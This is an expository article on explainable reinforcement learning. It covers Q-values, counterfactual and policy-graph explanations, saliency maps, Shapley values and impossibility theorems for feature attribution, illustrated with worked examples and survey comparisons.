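# Explainable reinforcement learning: the methods of Madumal and Doshi-Velez, and how explanation differs from formal justification

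## What has to be explained when an agent learns by trial and error?

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why an agent that learned by trial and error acts as it does. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody shows it the correct action. Such agents have beaten people at Go, chess and poker, and engineers are developing others to drive cars and plan medical treatment, where an accident investigator or a doctor will want reasons for the agent's decisions. Few studies of how to provide those reasons existed before 2017, according to *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews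 more than 250.

### Rewards and Q-values

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action, a rule that assigns rewards, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. If the rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3, \ldots$ follow an action, their discounted total is

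$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

and the Q-value of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the discounted total to expect on average from taking that action and then following a given policy.

Take a warehouse robot whose battery is nearly flat. It can carry a small parcel to the next shelf, which earns a reward of 2 and drains the battery, so that the run ends. Or it can drive to the charging dock, for a reward of −1. Four times in five the dock is free, and the robot charges and at its next step delivers a large parcel for a reward of 5. One time in five another robot occupies the dock and the run ends there. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

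$$Q(\text{low battery, carry}) = 2$$

$$Q(\text{low battery, dock}) = -1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 5 = 2.6$$

An agent that picks the larger Q-value drives to the dock, although the dock has the smaller immediate reward. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the dock is worth only 1, and the robot should carry the small parcel. The robot should also carry the parcel if $\gamma$ stays at 0.9 but the dock is free three times in five, because the dock is then worth 1.7. The sensor readings are the same in all three cases. The decision depends on the $\gamma$ an engineer chose and on how busy the dock usually is, so an explanation that cites only the sensor readings would miss both.

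### How learning discards the reasons

The calculation above uses the probability 0.8, which a learning robot does not have. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state in which the agent lands, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After the first trip to a free dock, the estimate for docking falls to −0.5, because the reward is −1 and the estimated value of a charged battery is still 0. Delivering the large parcel then raises the estimate for that delivery to 2.5. On the next trip to a free dock, the update includes part of that 2.5, and the docking estimate rises to 0.375. Over many trips, provided the robot keeps trying both actions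 and the step size shrinks, the docking estimate settles at its correct value of 2.6, and the estimate for the other action settles at 2. The robot keeps no record of the trips that produced these numbers.

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) describe the loss similarly, saying that the "why" behind good actions disappears as the policy converges on them. They add that delayed rewards make this worse, because an important action may carry no positive reward of its own. The trip to the dock is an example of such an action.

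Q-learning is also model-free, meaning it learns from samples of experience without estimating how the environment responds to actions. Unlike a model-based agent, the warehouse robot therefore cannot even print a forecast of the next state.

A table of Q-values is enough for a robot with a handful of states, but it is impractical for a video game, where the number of possible screens is astronomical. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early and influential example, the deep Q-network. It takes the last four frames of an Atari game, reduces them to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and returns one Q-value for each available action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The agent plays the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional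 random move. Tested on seven games, it outperformed all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. By 2020, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a later system had succeeded at 57 games. When the agent chooses to move left, the network's output explains the choice only as a short list of numbers in which the one for "left" is the largest. Anyone can inspect the weights that produced those numbers, but there are well over half a million of them.

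An analyst cannot, in general, work out from a Q-value which future the agent was expecting. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) showed this in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with a small example in which an agent makes two moves, each up or down. Going up twice or down twice earns 2, and the mixed routes earn 1. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, and the starting position has a value of 2 whether the agent plans to go up twice or down twice, so an analyst cannot tell from these values which plan it is following.

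The proof relies on ties of this sort, and anyone with access to the environment could run the policy forward and watch what happens. But what happens may differ from what the agent's estimates are based on. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed record of past play. The weaker agent stopped drawing cards too early. Because the researchers had recorded expected future states alongside the Q-values during training, they could see that its estimates put too much weight on going bust.

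### Where classifiers are easier

Many explanation methods come from work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph. A policy looks similar from outside because it takes in features and outputs one action. Researchers have applied several classifier methods to agents, as Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) note in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They accept the similarity but object that these methods look for the cause of a decision in the current input, when an agent's decision can have causes elsewhere.

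They illustrate this with an agent on a grid that must pick up a key and take it to the lock of the same colour. Stepping on an ice square carries a small chance of a large penalty. When a user asks why the agent moved right, three answers can all be true: it picked up the blue key some time ago, the blue lock is several moves away in that direction, and it prefers speed to safety, so it takes the short way over the ice.

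The past may be less of a problem than it seems, because the state in a Markov decision process already records that the agent holds the blue key. A method that examines inputs can therefore find the key, but not how the agent got it. The agent's preference for speed comes from the relative sizes of the rewards, which are the same in every state, so scoring the inputs to this one move will not reveal it.

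Delayed rewards add another difficulty. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that the score in an Atari game may reflect an action only after thousands of steps. Working out which earlier actions earned the points is called the credit assignment problem, and Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, give it as one reason why so few explanation methods deal with agents. Another reason is that an agent's data, unlike the photographs in a classifier's training set, are not independent samples, because each action determines which states, and therefore which further actions, the agent can reach.

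That matters for any explanation that describes an altered situation, as when a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. In an interview for AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin gave the example of a chess position in which a certain move would have been the best one. The position closely resembled the one on the board, but no legal sequence of moves led from one to the other.

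### The terms of the field

A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the whole policy. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys and counted 105 papers that explain single actions and 192 that explain policies. Only 3 set out to explain what the agent is optimising, although some of the others cite the agent's objectives as reasons for an action. Rachum and colleagues also describe a fault that neither kind of explanation suits. A music recommender works well except that it plays "The Final Countdown" for one query in ten. The song is a fine choice on any single occasion, so a local explanation has nothing unusual to explain, while a global explanation must also account for millions of other songs.

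A post hoc explanation is an explanation of an agent that nobody built to be readable. Researchers can avoid the need for one by training a readable policy from the start, such as a list of rules or a decision tree, which is a flowchart of simple tests. Or they can keep the unreadable agent and explain a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate it. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an experiment in which a decision tree learned to copy an agent in a Mario game. Deeper trees earned more reward but were harder to read, and the copy still fell short of the original. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) add in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that even with a good surrogate, the explanation describes the approximation rather than the original agent.

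A contrastive explanation answers "why this action and not that one?" Many philosophers and psychologists hold that all why-questions have this form, though the alternative is often unspoken. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. The heat explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since it was a reason to do either. Similarly, a low battery explains why the warehouse robot did not set off with the large parcel, but not why it passed over the small one, which it could still have carried on a low battery. Some methods answer such questions with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how variables affect one another.

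Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the agent's decision. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful. Milani and colleagues discuss systems that learn from people's explanations of actions and then produce similar sentences about an agent's moves. These sentences may raise trust in the agent, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation behind its moves.

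Task prediction tests whether a person or program can say what the agent will do next. It fits Bekkemoen's account of explainable AI, in which understanding a system includes knowing how it will behave in unseen situations. But good prediction does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Someone who has watched the warehouse robot for a day will predict each trip to the dock but may not know why the robot goes there. Conversely, a printout of a deep Q-network's weights is completely faithful but would not help anyone predict the agent's moves.

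### One turn at a junction

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use the example of a self-driving car to separate things that a plain "why?" does not distinguish. At a junction, a road sign gives the direction of the destination and its distance, 10 miles. The car turns right, as the sign directs. A left turn would also have led there, by an equally long route.

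Someone who asks why the car turned right may want to know which parts of the input mattered. Beechey and colleagues compare two cars that look the same to an observer, because both turn right when they can read the whole sign. The first uses only the direction and picks at random without it, while the second turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance. For each car, seeing the full sign raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. They attribute all of that rise to the direction in the first car, and 0.25 each to the direction and the distance in the second.

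Someone may instead ask what the agent expected. A learned agent's expectations are the estimates it has stored. Even if a car steers only by the direction on a sign, its estimate of how far it still has to go depends on the distance on the sign. That estimate may be wrong, like the blackjack agent's estimates.

The effects the turn would have are a separate matter. The direction on the sign determined which way the car went but didn't affect the length of the trip, because both routes are equally long.

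People also ask "why?" when they want to know whether the turn was right. Beechey and colleagues do not treat that as a target of explanation, and answering it requires a standard from outside the agent. If the standard is distance, a car that misread the sign and went left chose just as well. If the car must never enter a closed road, neither the sign nor the estimate can show whether the turn was right, so somebody has to check it against the map and the rule, which is a matter of justification.

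## What kinds of explanation have been proposed?

Most explanations of a learned agent deal with either its whole policy or a single action. In a journal survey published in October 2026, which covers papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 176 works on policies and 90 on single actions. Only 13 explain a sequence of actions, for instance by marking the moments that led an agent to lose a game of Pong.

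Half of the works on policies give the agent a readable policy or make a readable copy of an unreadable one. Verma and colleagues (2018), for example, trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a human-readable program that drove as much like the network as possible. Puiutta and Veith (2020) report in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the program drove slower laps than the network but steered more smoothly and coped better with blocked sensors and unfamiliar tracks. Most of the other works on policies make the states or rewards easier to read or offer a policy summary, a small set of examples chosen to show how the agent behaves.

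To explain single actions, 54 works identify which parts of the input mattered, often with a saliency map that colours the important pixels. Another 31 describe the outcomes to expect from the action. One method in this second group is the action influence model of Madumal and colleagues, a causal graph that ties each link between variables to an action of the agent. Another is reward decomposition, which splits the reward into meaningful types and learns a separate Q-value for each.

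### Templates and success rates

Researchers were describing expected outcomes before deep reinforcement learning existed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) starts its history in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that could explain a conclusion by listing the rules used to reach it. A table of Q-values contains no such rules. In 2009 Khan, Poupart and Black proposed what they called a minimal sufficient explanation, for systems that recommend an action to a person. The statement that the recommended action has the highest Q-value is true but doesn't help the person, so their method fills in sentence templates about how often the action is expected to lead to future rewards. For the warehouse robot with the nearly flat battery, such a sentence might read, "Drive to the dock, because this leads to a large delivery four times in five,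 more often than any other action."

Dodson and colleagues (2011) used templates to advise students on which courses to take. One of their explanations was that course x would allow the student to take courses y and z later.

A program that has the full Markov decision process can calculate a figure such as "four times in five", but a model-free agent doesn't have the probabilities it would need. Cruz and colleagues (2019) had the agent keep a memory during training and use it to work out, for each state, how likely it is to reach the goal and how many steps that should take. In an example from Milani and colleagues, the resulting explanation is that one action has an 85% chance of success and the alternative has a 38% chance.

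This kind of memory requires a lot of computing resources in a large task, so Cruz and colleagues later used a numerical formula to estimate the chance of success from the Q-value. Any such formula depends on assumptions about the rewards. The docking robot's Q-value of 2.6 comes from a 0.8 chance of delivering a parcel worth 5, but a certain delivery of a parcel worth 4 would give the same value.

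### Comparing two futures

Van der Waa and colleagues (2018) let the user choose the alternative. A user might ask, for example, why the robot drove to the dock instead of carrying the small parcel. The method predicts the consequences of the robot's choice and of the user's alternative, then reports the differences. To do this, it needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, which a designer can supply or a program can learn by observation. It also needs a way to translate raw states and actions into terms the user knows, such as "dock occupied" or "parcel delivered".

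In a hundred simulated runs, docking would lead to about 80 large deliveries and 20 runs that end at an occupied dock, while carrying would lead to 100 small deliveries. The average undiscounted reward would be 3 for docking and 2 for carrying. This answer reflects how often the dock is free, which a list of sensor readings does not.

But the forecast comes from the simulator, not from the agent. An accurate simulator would have forecast the correct odds for Yau and colleagues' weaker blackjack agent, and so would not have revealed the faulty estimates behind the agent's play. The simulator may also be inaccurate. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that chance events and training errors can make repeated simulation imprecise.

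Someone also has to choose the alternative action, since, as Dazeley and colleagues note, nobody can go through every other angle at which a self-driving car might have turned its wheel. A single alternative action does not determine a whole future, because the agent must keep acting afterwards. Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022) start with the user's action and then let the agent follow its own policy. They also train extra models alongside the agent, one for each type of reward, and use them to compare how strongly each type influences this sequence and the agent's own.

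Users may want an explanation broader than either sequence. Puiutta and Veith report that people in van der Waa and colleagues' study tended to prefer explanations of the policy to explanations of single actions.

### Changing the state until the action changes

A counterfactual state is close to the present state, but the agent would have acted differently in it. If someone asks why the warehouse robot is not setting off with the large parcel, the counterfactual state is one where the robot is in the same aisle but has a charged battery.

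A video game screen is harder to alter than a battery reading, because it has thousands of pixels and most ways of changing them produce something that could never appear in the game. As Saulières describes, Olson and colleagues (2021) therefore used a record of the agent's states and actions to train neural networks to draw the altered screen. One network, the encoder, compresses each screen into a code. A second network learns to predict from the code which actions the agent favours, while the encoder learns to leave that information out. A third, the generator, learns to redraw the screen from the code and the agent's action probabilities.

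The code contains little about the choice of action, so the generator has to rely on the probabilities for that information. To get a counterfactual state, the user combines the code for the current screen with probabilities that favour a different action. The generator should then draw a similar screen on which the agent would take that action.

Generated images meant to show what would have changed an agent's action are not always useful. In one example, an agent playing Ms Pac-Man moved right, and two methods each generated an image to show what would have made it move left. Olson and colleagues' method produced a maze with no Ms Pac-Man in it. A newer method by Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) placed her, partly visible, in a safe spot on the left. Saulières finds only the newer image convincing, though the comparison is a single example from the paper that introduced the newer method.

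Even a perfect picture of a counterfactual state can vary only what the state contains. The warehouse robot's best choice also depends on the discount factor and on how often the dock is free, neither of which is part of its state. The agent may also be unable to reach the altered state from the present one, as with the chess position that no legal moves could reach. Gajcin and Dusparic addressed this second problem in 2024 by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state. Saulières found only five works on counterfactual states.

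### Drawing the policy as a graph

Explaining a whole policy one action at a time would take a great many explanations. Topin and Veloso (2019) instead summarise the policy in an abstract policy graph. Each node is an abstract state (a group of similar states), and each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving from one group to another.

One way to build such a graph is to record the agent at work, group the states and count the moves between groups. If the robot's battery is low 50 times and charged at the next step in 40 of those cases, the arrow from "low battery" to "charged" gets a probability of 0.8. A second arrow leads from "low battery" to "dock occupied" with a probability of 0.2. A single arrow leads from "charged" to "large parcel delivered". A reader can see from the graph that the robot goes to the dock on the way to a delivery.

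The result depends on how the states are grouped. Topin and Veloso's method requires features with yes-or-no values. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) group states by the features that the agent relies on, and show a typical state and its action for each group. Any grouping loses detail. Suppose the dock is free nine times in ten at night and seven times in ten by day, and docking is the better choice at both times. If the robot docks equally often at night and by day, a graph that combines night and day shows a 0.8 probability that the dock is free, which is wrong for both.

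Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) use a related kind of graph to show what has to happen rather than what usually happens. They look for landmarks, which are conditions the agent must meet on the way to its goal, and graph the order in which it can meet them. For the warehouse robot, a charged battery is a landmark on the way to delivering the large parcel.

### Five surveys, five classifications

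Puiutta and Veith sort methods the way researchers sort explanations of classifiers, by whether the explanation is local or global and whether the model is readable from the start or explained post hoc. Later surveys tried to find divisions that suit reinforcement learning better. Milani and colleagues separate methods that explain the importance of features, methods that explain the learning process and the Markov decision process, and methods that explain behaviour at the level of the policy. Qing and colleagues sort methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. A method explains the task by showing how the agent divides it into subtasks. For example, a Minecraft agent given the task "stack blue" finds a blue block, picks it up and puts it down.

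Dazeley and colleagues start from a psychological account of how people explain behaviour. They call an explanation "broad" if it combines several systems and several levels, from what the agent perceived to its goals and the expectations of the people around it. They find that most existing work covers only perception and action. An explanation that included goals might be that the agent passed up a faster route because another was safer. Saulières sorts methods first by what they explain and then by how they explain it.

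The same methods end up in quite different places:

| Survey | Action influence model | Reward decomposition | Expected consequences (van der Waa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Post hoc, local | Post hoc, global | Post hoc, local and global |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Contrastive explanation of actions | Contrastive explanation of actions | Contrastive explanation of actions |
| Milani and colleagues | Learning process and decision process: model of the domain | Learning process and decision process: reward | Not included |
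| Qing and colleagues | Agent model: counterfactual | Reward | State: prediction of the future |
| Saulières | Action: expected state | Action: expected reward | Sequence: counterfactual |

Some of these disagreements are easy to resolve. For example, reward decomposition can be classified as a global explanation because the agent learns the separate Q-values for every state, and as an explanation of an action because the user usually sees two actions compared in one state.

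Whether reward decomposition is post hoc matters more in practice. Puiutta and Veith say it is, but Milani and colleagues say it cannot be, because a designer must split the reward before the agent starts to learn. If they are right, the method cannot help someone whose agent is already trained. That may be slightly too strong, since anyone who can run the agent and knows the reward types could estimate the separate Q-values afterwards, though these would be new estimates, not the values the agent used to choose its actions.

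Qing and colleagues group the action influence model with Olson's counterfactual states because both are counterfactual. But Madumal and colleagues change the action and calculate what would follow, while Olson and colleagues change the state and look for a different action. In that respect, the action influence model is closer to van der Waa's method, which Qing and colleagues put in a different group.

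Qing and colleagues also criticise Milani and colleagues' classes for overlapping, and say their own classes avoid this ambiguity. Yet they list one method, the linear model U-tree, under both the agent's model and the state. A linear model U-tree is a decision tree with a simple formula at each leaf, trained to imitate a network's Q-values. Both labels fit because the tree is a readable model and also shows which features matter.

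None of the five classifications separates methods by where the explanation gets its information, which is the first thing to ask when judging faithfulness. Reward decomposition explains a choice with separate Q-values that add up to the total the agent uses to compare actions. The action influence model uses a graph drawn by a person and equations fitted to data from the agent's training. Both can produce a sentence about why one action was better than another, and Milani and colleagues put them in the same class. But the graph could misrepresent what produced the agent's choice in a way that the separate Q-values could not.

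### What is missing

The surveys agree that too few researchers test their explanations on people. Only five of the methods that Puiutta and Veith selected had been evaluated for whether users found them satisfying or useful. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of 49 papers, and Saulières found them in 55 of 238. The share is about a quarter in both, although Saulières covers more recent work. According to Qing and colleagues, many papers support their claims only by describing examples. Milani and colleagues add that some user studies measure whether people believe an explanation is useful, but not whether it is.

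Comparisons are just as rare. Saulières counts 55 works out of 238 that compare their explanations with those of another method for explaining agents. In 2022 Milani and colleagues called for two kinds of common benchmark. One would compare explanations of the same type, preferably on tasks with a known right answer. For example, researchers could test methods that produce decision trees on a task where the best policy is known to be a decision tree. The other would set a single goal, such as helping users predict what the agent will do, and allow any type of explanation.

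Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for methods that score the importance of features. It includes shared environments and measures of fidelity, stability and computing time. Pierson and colleagues (2024) compared different types of explanation in one user study, including policy summaries with and without saliency maps and graphs of the agent's behaviour.

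## Why is it not enough to show which inputs mattered?

Feature attribution shows which inputs mattered by scoring how much each one affected the output. A saliency map is a picture of those scores.

### How to make a saliency map

One way is to use gradients. Near the current screen $s_0$, a deep Q-network behaves roughly like a linear function of the pixels:

$$Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

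Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the Q-value changes as one pixel gets brighter, and the map colours the pixels with the largest entries. These scores are quick to compute and have an exact meaning, but the map can be hard to read. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows such a map for a Ms Pac-Man agent that has just chosen to move right. It marks a vague region of the maze, and a viewer can't tell which objects the agent is responding to. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) suggests that these maps are hard to read because changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an unrealistic screen.

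Greydanus and colleagues blur a small part of the screen instead and measure how much the output changes. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is largest at a chosen point and fades with distance. The altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurry around the chosen point and sharp elsewhere. If the point is on the ball in Pong, the agent becomes less certain where the ball is. The network gives each action a score, and if $u(I)$ is the list of those scores, the saliency of the point is

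$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2$$

Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction gives the map. The agents in this study also estimate their future reward, and applying the same calculation to that estimate gives a second map.

Iyer and colleagues paint over a whole object, such as a ghost or a cherry, with the background colour and subtract the new Q-value from the old one. The difference is positive if the object's presence raises the Q-value and negative if it lowers it. The blurring method squares the change, so it loses its sign.

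Other researchers build the map into the agent. An attention layer in the network computes a weight for each region of the image and passes on more information from regions with larger weights. These weights can serve as a map, so no one has to disturb the image to make one. They show how much information from each region gets through, but not what the later layers do with it.

Even a correct saliency map can mislead about why an agent chose an action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a Q-value mixes how good the state is with how good the action is. Suppose covering the warehouse robot's battery gauge raised its Q-value for docking from 2.6 to 3.6 and its Q-value for carrying from 2 to 3. The gauge would look important for both actions, but the robot would still choose docking by the same margin.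 The blurring method has a similar problem. If blurring part of the input adds the same amount to every action's score, the method counts that part as salient even though the action probabilities don't change.

### Shapley values

Covering one input at a time can also miss inputs that duplicate each other. If a robot has two battery gauges and either is enough, covering one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, avoids this by considering every combination. For feature $i$ in a set of features $F$, it is

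$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known. Put another way, someone reveals the features one at a time in a random order, and $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ appears. Take a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties make a majority, so each party turns defeat into victory only when it is the second to join, which happens in a third of the possible orders. All three get a Shapley value of 1/3.

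Shapley proved that this is the only way of sharing credit that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the result with every feature known and the result with none known. Features that contribute equally to every combination must get equal scores, and a feature that never changes the result must get zero. When two games are added together, each feature's scores must add too.

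What a score means for an agent depends on the choice of $v$. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, compare three choices:

| Output to divide among the features | What a score measures |
|---|---|
| Probability of an action | How much the feature influenced the choice |
| Estimated future reward | How much the feature influenced the prediction |
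| Reward the agent would collect if it knew only some features of this state | How much the feature helped performance |

The three can give different scores. In noughts and crosses, suppose the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the estimated reward is zero on every board, and all nine squares score zero for the prediction. For performance, the opponent's two marks score highest, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block.

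A feature can even hurt performance. In one example from Beechey and colleagues, a taxi agent has not yet picked up its passenger, and the destination gets a negative score. This is because an agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to drive to the destination with an empty cab. Earlier researchers had applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to policies or value estimates, but Beechey and colleagues object that neither use explains how well the agent performs.

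All these scores require a decision about what the agent would do if it didn't know a feature, since a network needs a value for every input. SHAP fills in the missing values without regard to the known features, which can produce impossible states. Beechey and colleagues instead average over the states the agent visits that match the known features.

That has its own drawback. In the full version of their road-sign example, the car meets two signs, "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles". Averaging over these two states gives direction and distance 0.25 each for the right turn, because either one is enough to identify the sign. The scores would be the same for a car that ignores distance completely. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that such scores reflect the information a feature carries, which may differ from what the policy computes.

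The number of combinations also doubles with each added feature. A Minesweeper board of 16 squares has 65,536 combinations, and Beechey and colleagues describe that game as near the limit for exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces a faster approximate method that can also follow an agent whose behaviour is still changing.

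### Moving the tunnel

People who look at a saliency map usually go on to explain the agent's behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test those explanations. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these made 46 claims. All 46 treated the salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence. In one of those cases, researchers suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added an extra pellet next to the path, which the agent did not eat.

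Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish changing the pixels from changing the state of the game. An Atari game stores the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, and draws the screen from them. Blurring the ball changes only the screen, and it produces an image the game would never draw, so the network's output may mean little. To test a claim about the ball, an experimenter should move the ball in the game and let the game redraw the screen. Even then, the experimenter must avoid changing too much at once. Moving the player, for example, may also change which enemies threaten it.

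They first tested a famous claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of the Atari games with adjustable states, to shift the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

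So the saliency depended on where the tunnel was, and the map on its own did not support the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent may still sometimes aim at them, because the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. It may instead have learned to aim at one part of the wall.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the score every few steps, randomising it, fixing it and making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, often because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Across three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward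 and the change in saliency was never above 0.29. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but gave little indication of how it affected the agent's behaviour.

In the last test, an enemy's saliency had little relation to its distance from the player, although people thought nearby enemies were more salient, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency on object maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

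### The impossibility theorems

Better software can't fix every problem with feature attribution, because some of them are mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing at how a model's output would change if one feature changed a little, a question that attribution seems well suited to answer.

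The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

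A model with one input illustrates the problem. Suppose three networks each take a robot's battery charge and return a score for driving to the dock. The current charge is 50%, and the baseline is an equal mix of 10% and 90%.

| Network | Score at 10% | At 45% | At 50% | At 55% | At 90% | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 50% | 2 | 2.9 | 3 | 3.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Flat near 50% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
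| Falling near 50% | 2 | 3.1 | 3 | 2.9 | 4 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to be $3 - (2+4)/2 = 0$ for all three scores, although a little more charge would raise the first, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. If the score at 90% were 2 instead of 4, every attribution would be 1, even though the scores near 50% would be the same.

The general proof works in the same way, by changing the model far from the input to give the attribution any chosen value. It therefore also requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to include the changed versions. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually rich enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods work correctly on them.

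Now suppose a user looks only at the attribution and must decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Call the lowest probability of a correct answer for any rising model the specificity, and the lowest for any falling model the sensitivity. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 1.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions revealed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. Gradients also provably work for small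 enough changes, while the theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail even then.

None of these networks was an agent, but a network that computes a Q-value is also a function of its inputs, so the theorem applies to its SHAP scores under the same conditions. The theorem does not cover blurring, because blurring is not complete. It also does not directly cover Beechey and colleagues' averaging method when features are correlated, because that method can credit a feature the policy ignores and so is not linear in the required sense.

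Correlated features are a problem even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead of single ones. Group scores would suit a game screen, where the pixels of a ball move together.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. For ten features, under an assumption about how fast the output can change, about 20,000 trials detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never flag an insensitive one. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Even then, the test result is weaker than a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that provably fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are.

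### Saliency as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still see a use for saliency maps as an exploratory tool, meaning that a map can suggest a hypothesis to test by experiment. There is good evidence that maps can do this.

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's moves in three Atari games, with a row of extra pixels at the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values there. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. Saliency maps showed that only the agents with real hints relied on those pixels. The researchers also showed videos of one agent of each kind to 31 students. Without maps, 48% thought the agent that relied on hints had the more robust strategy and 36% chose the control agent. With maps, 26% chose the agent that relied on hints and 58% chose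 the control agent.

Maps also helped with an agent that played Ms Pac-Man badly. They showed that it was not tracking the ghosts, but not why. This led the researchers to check the reward function, where they found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

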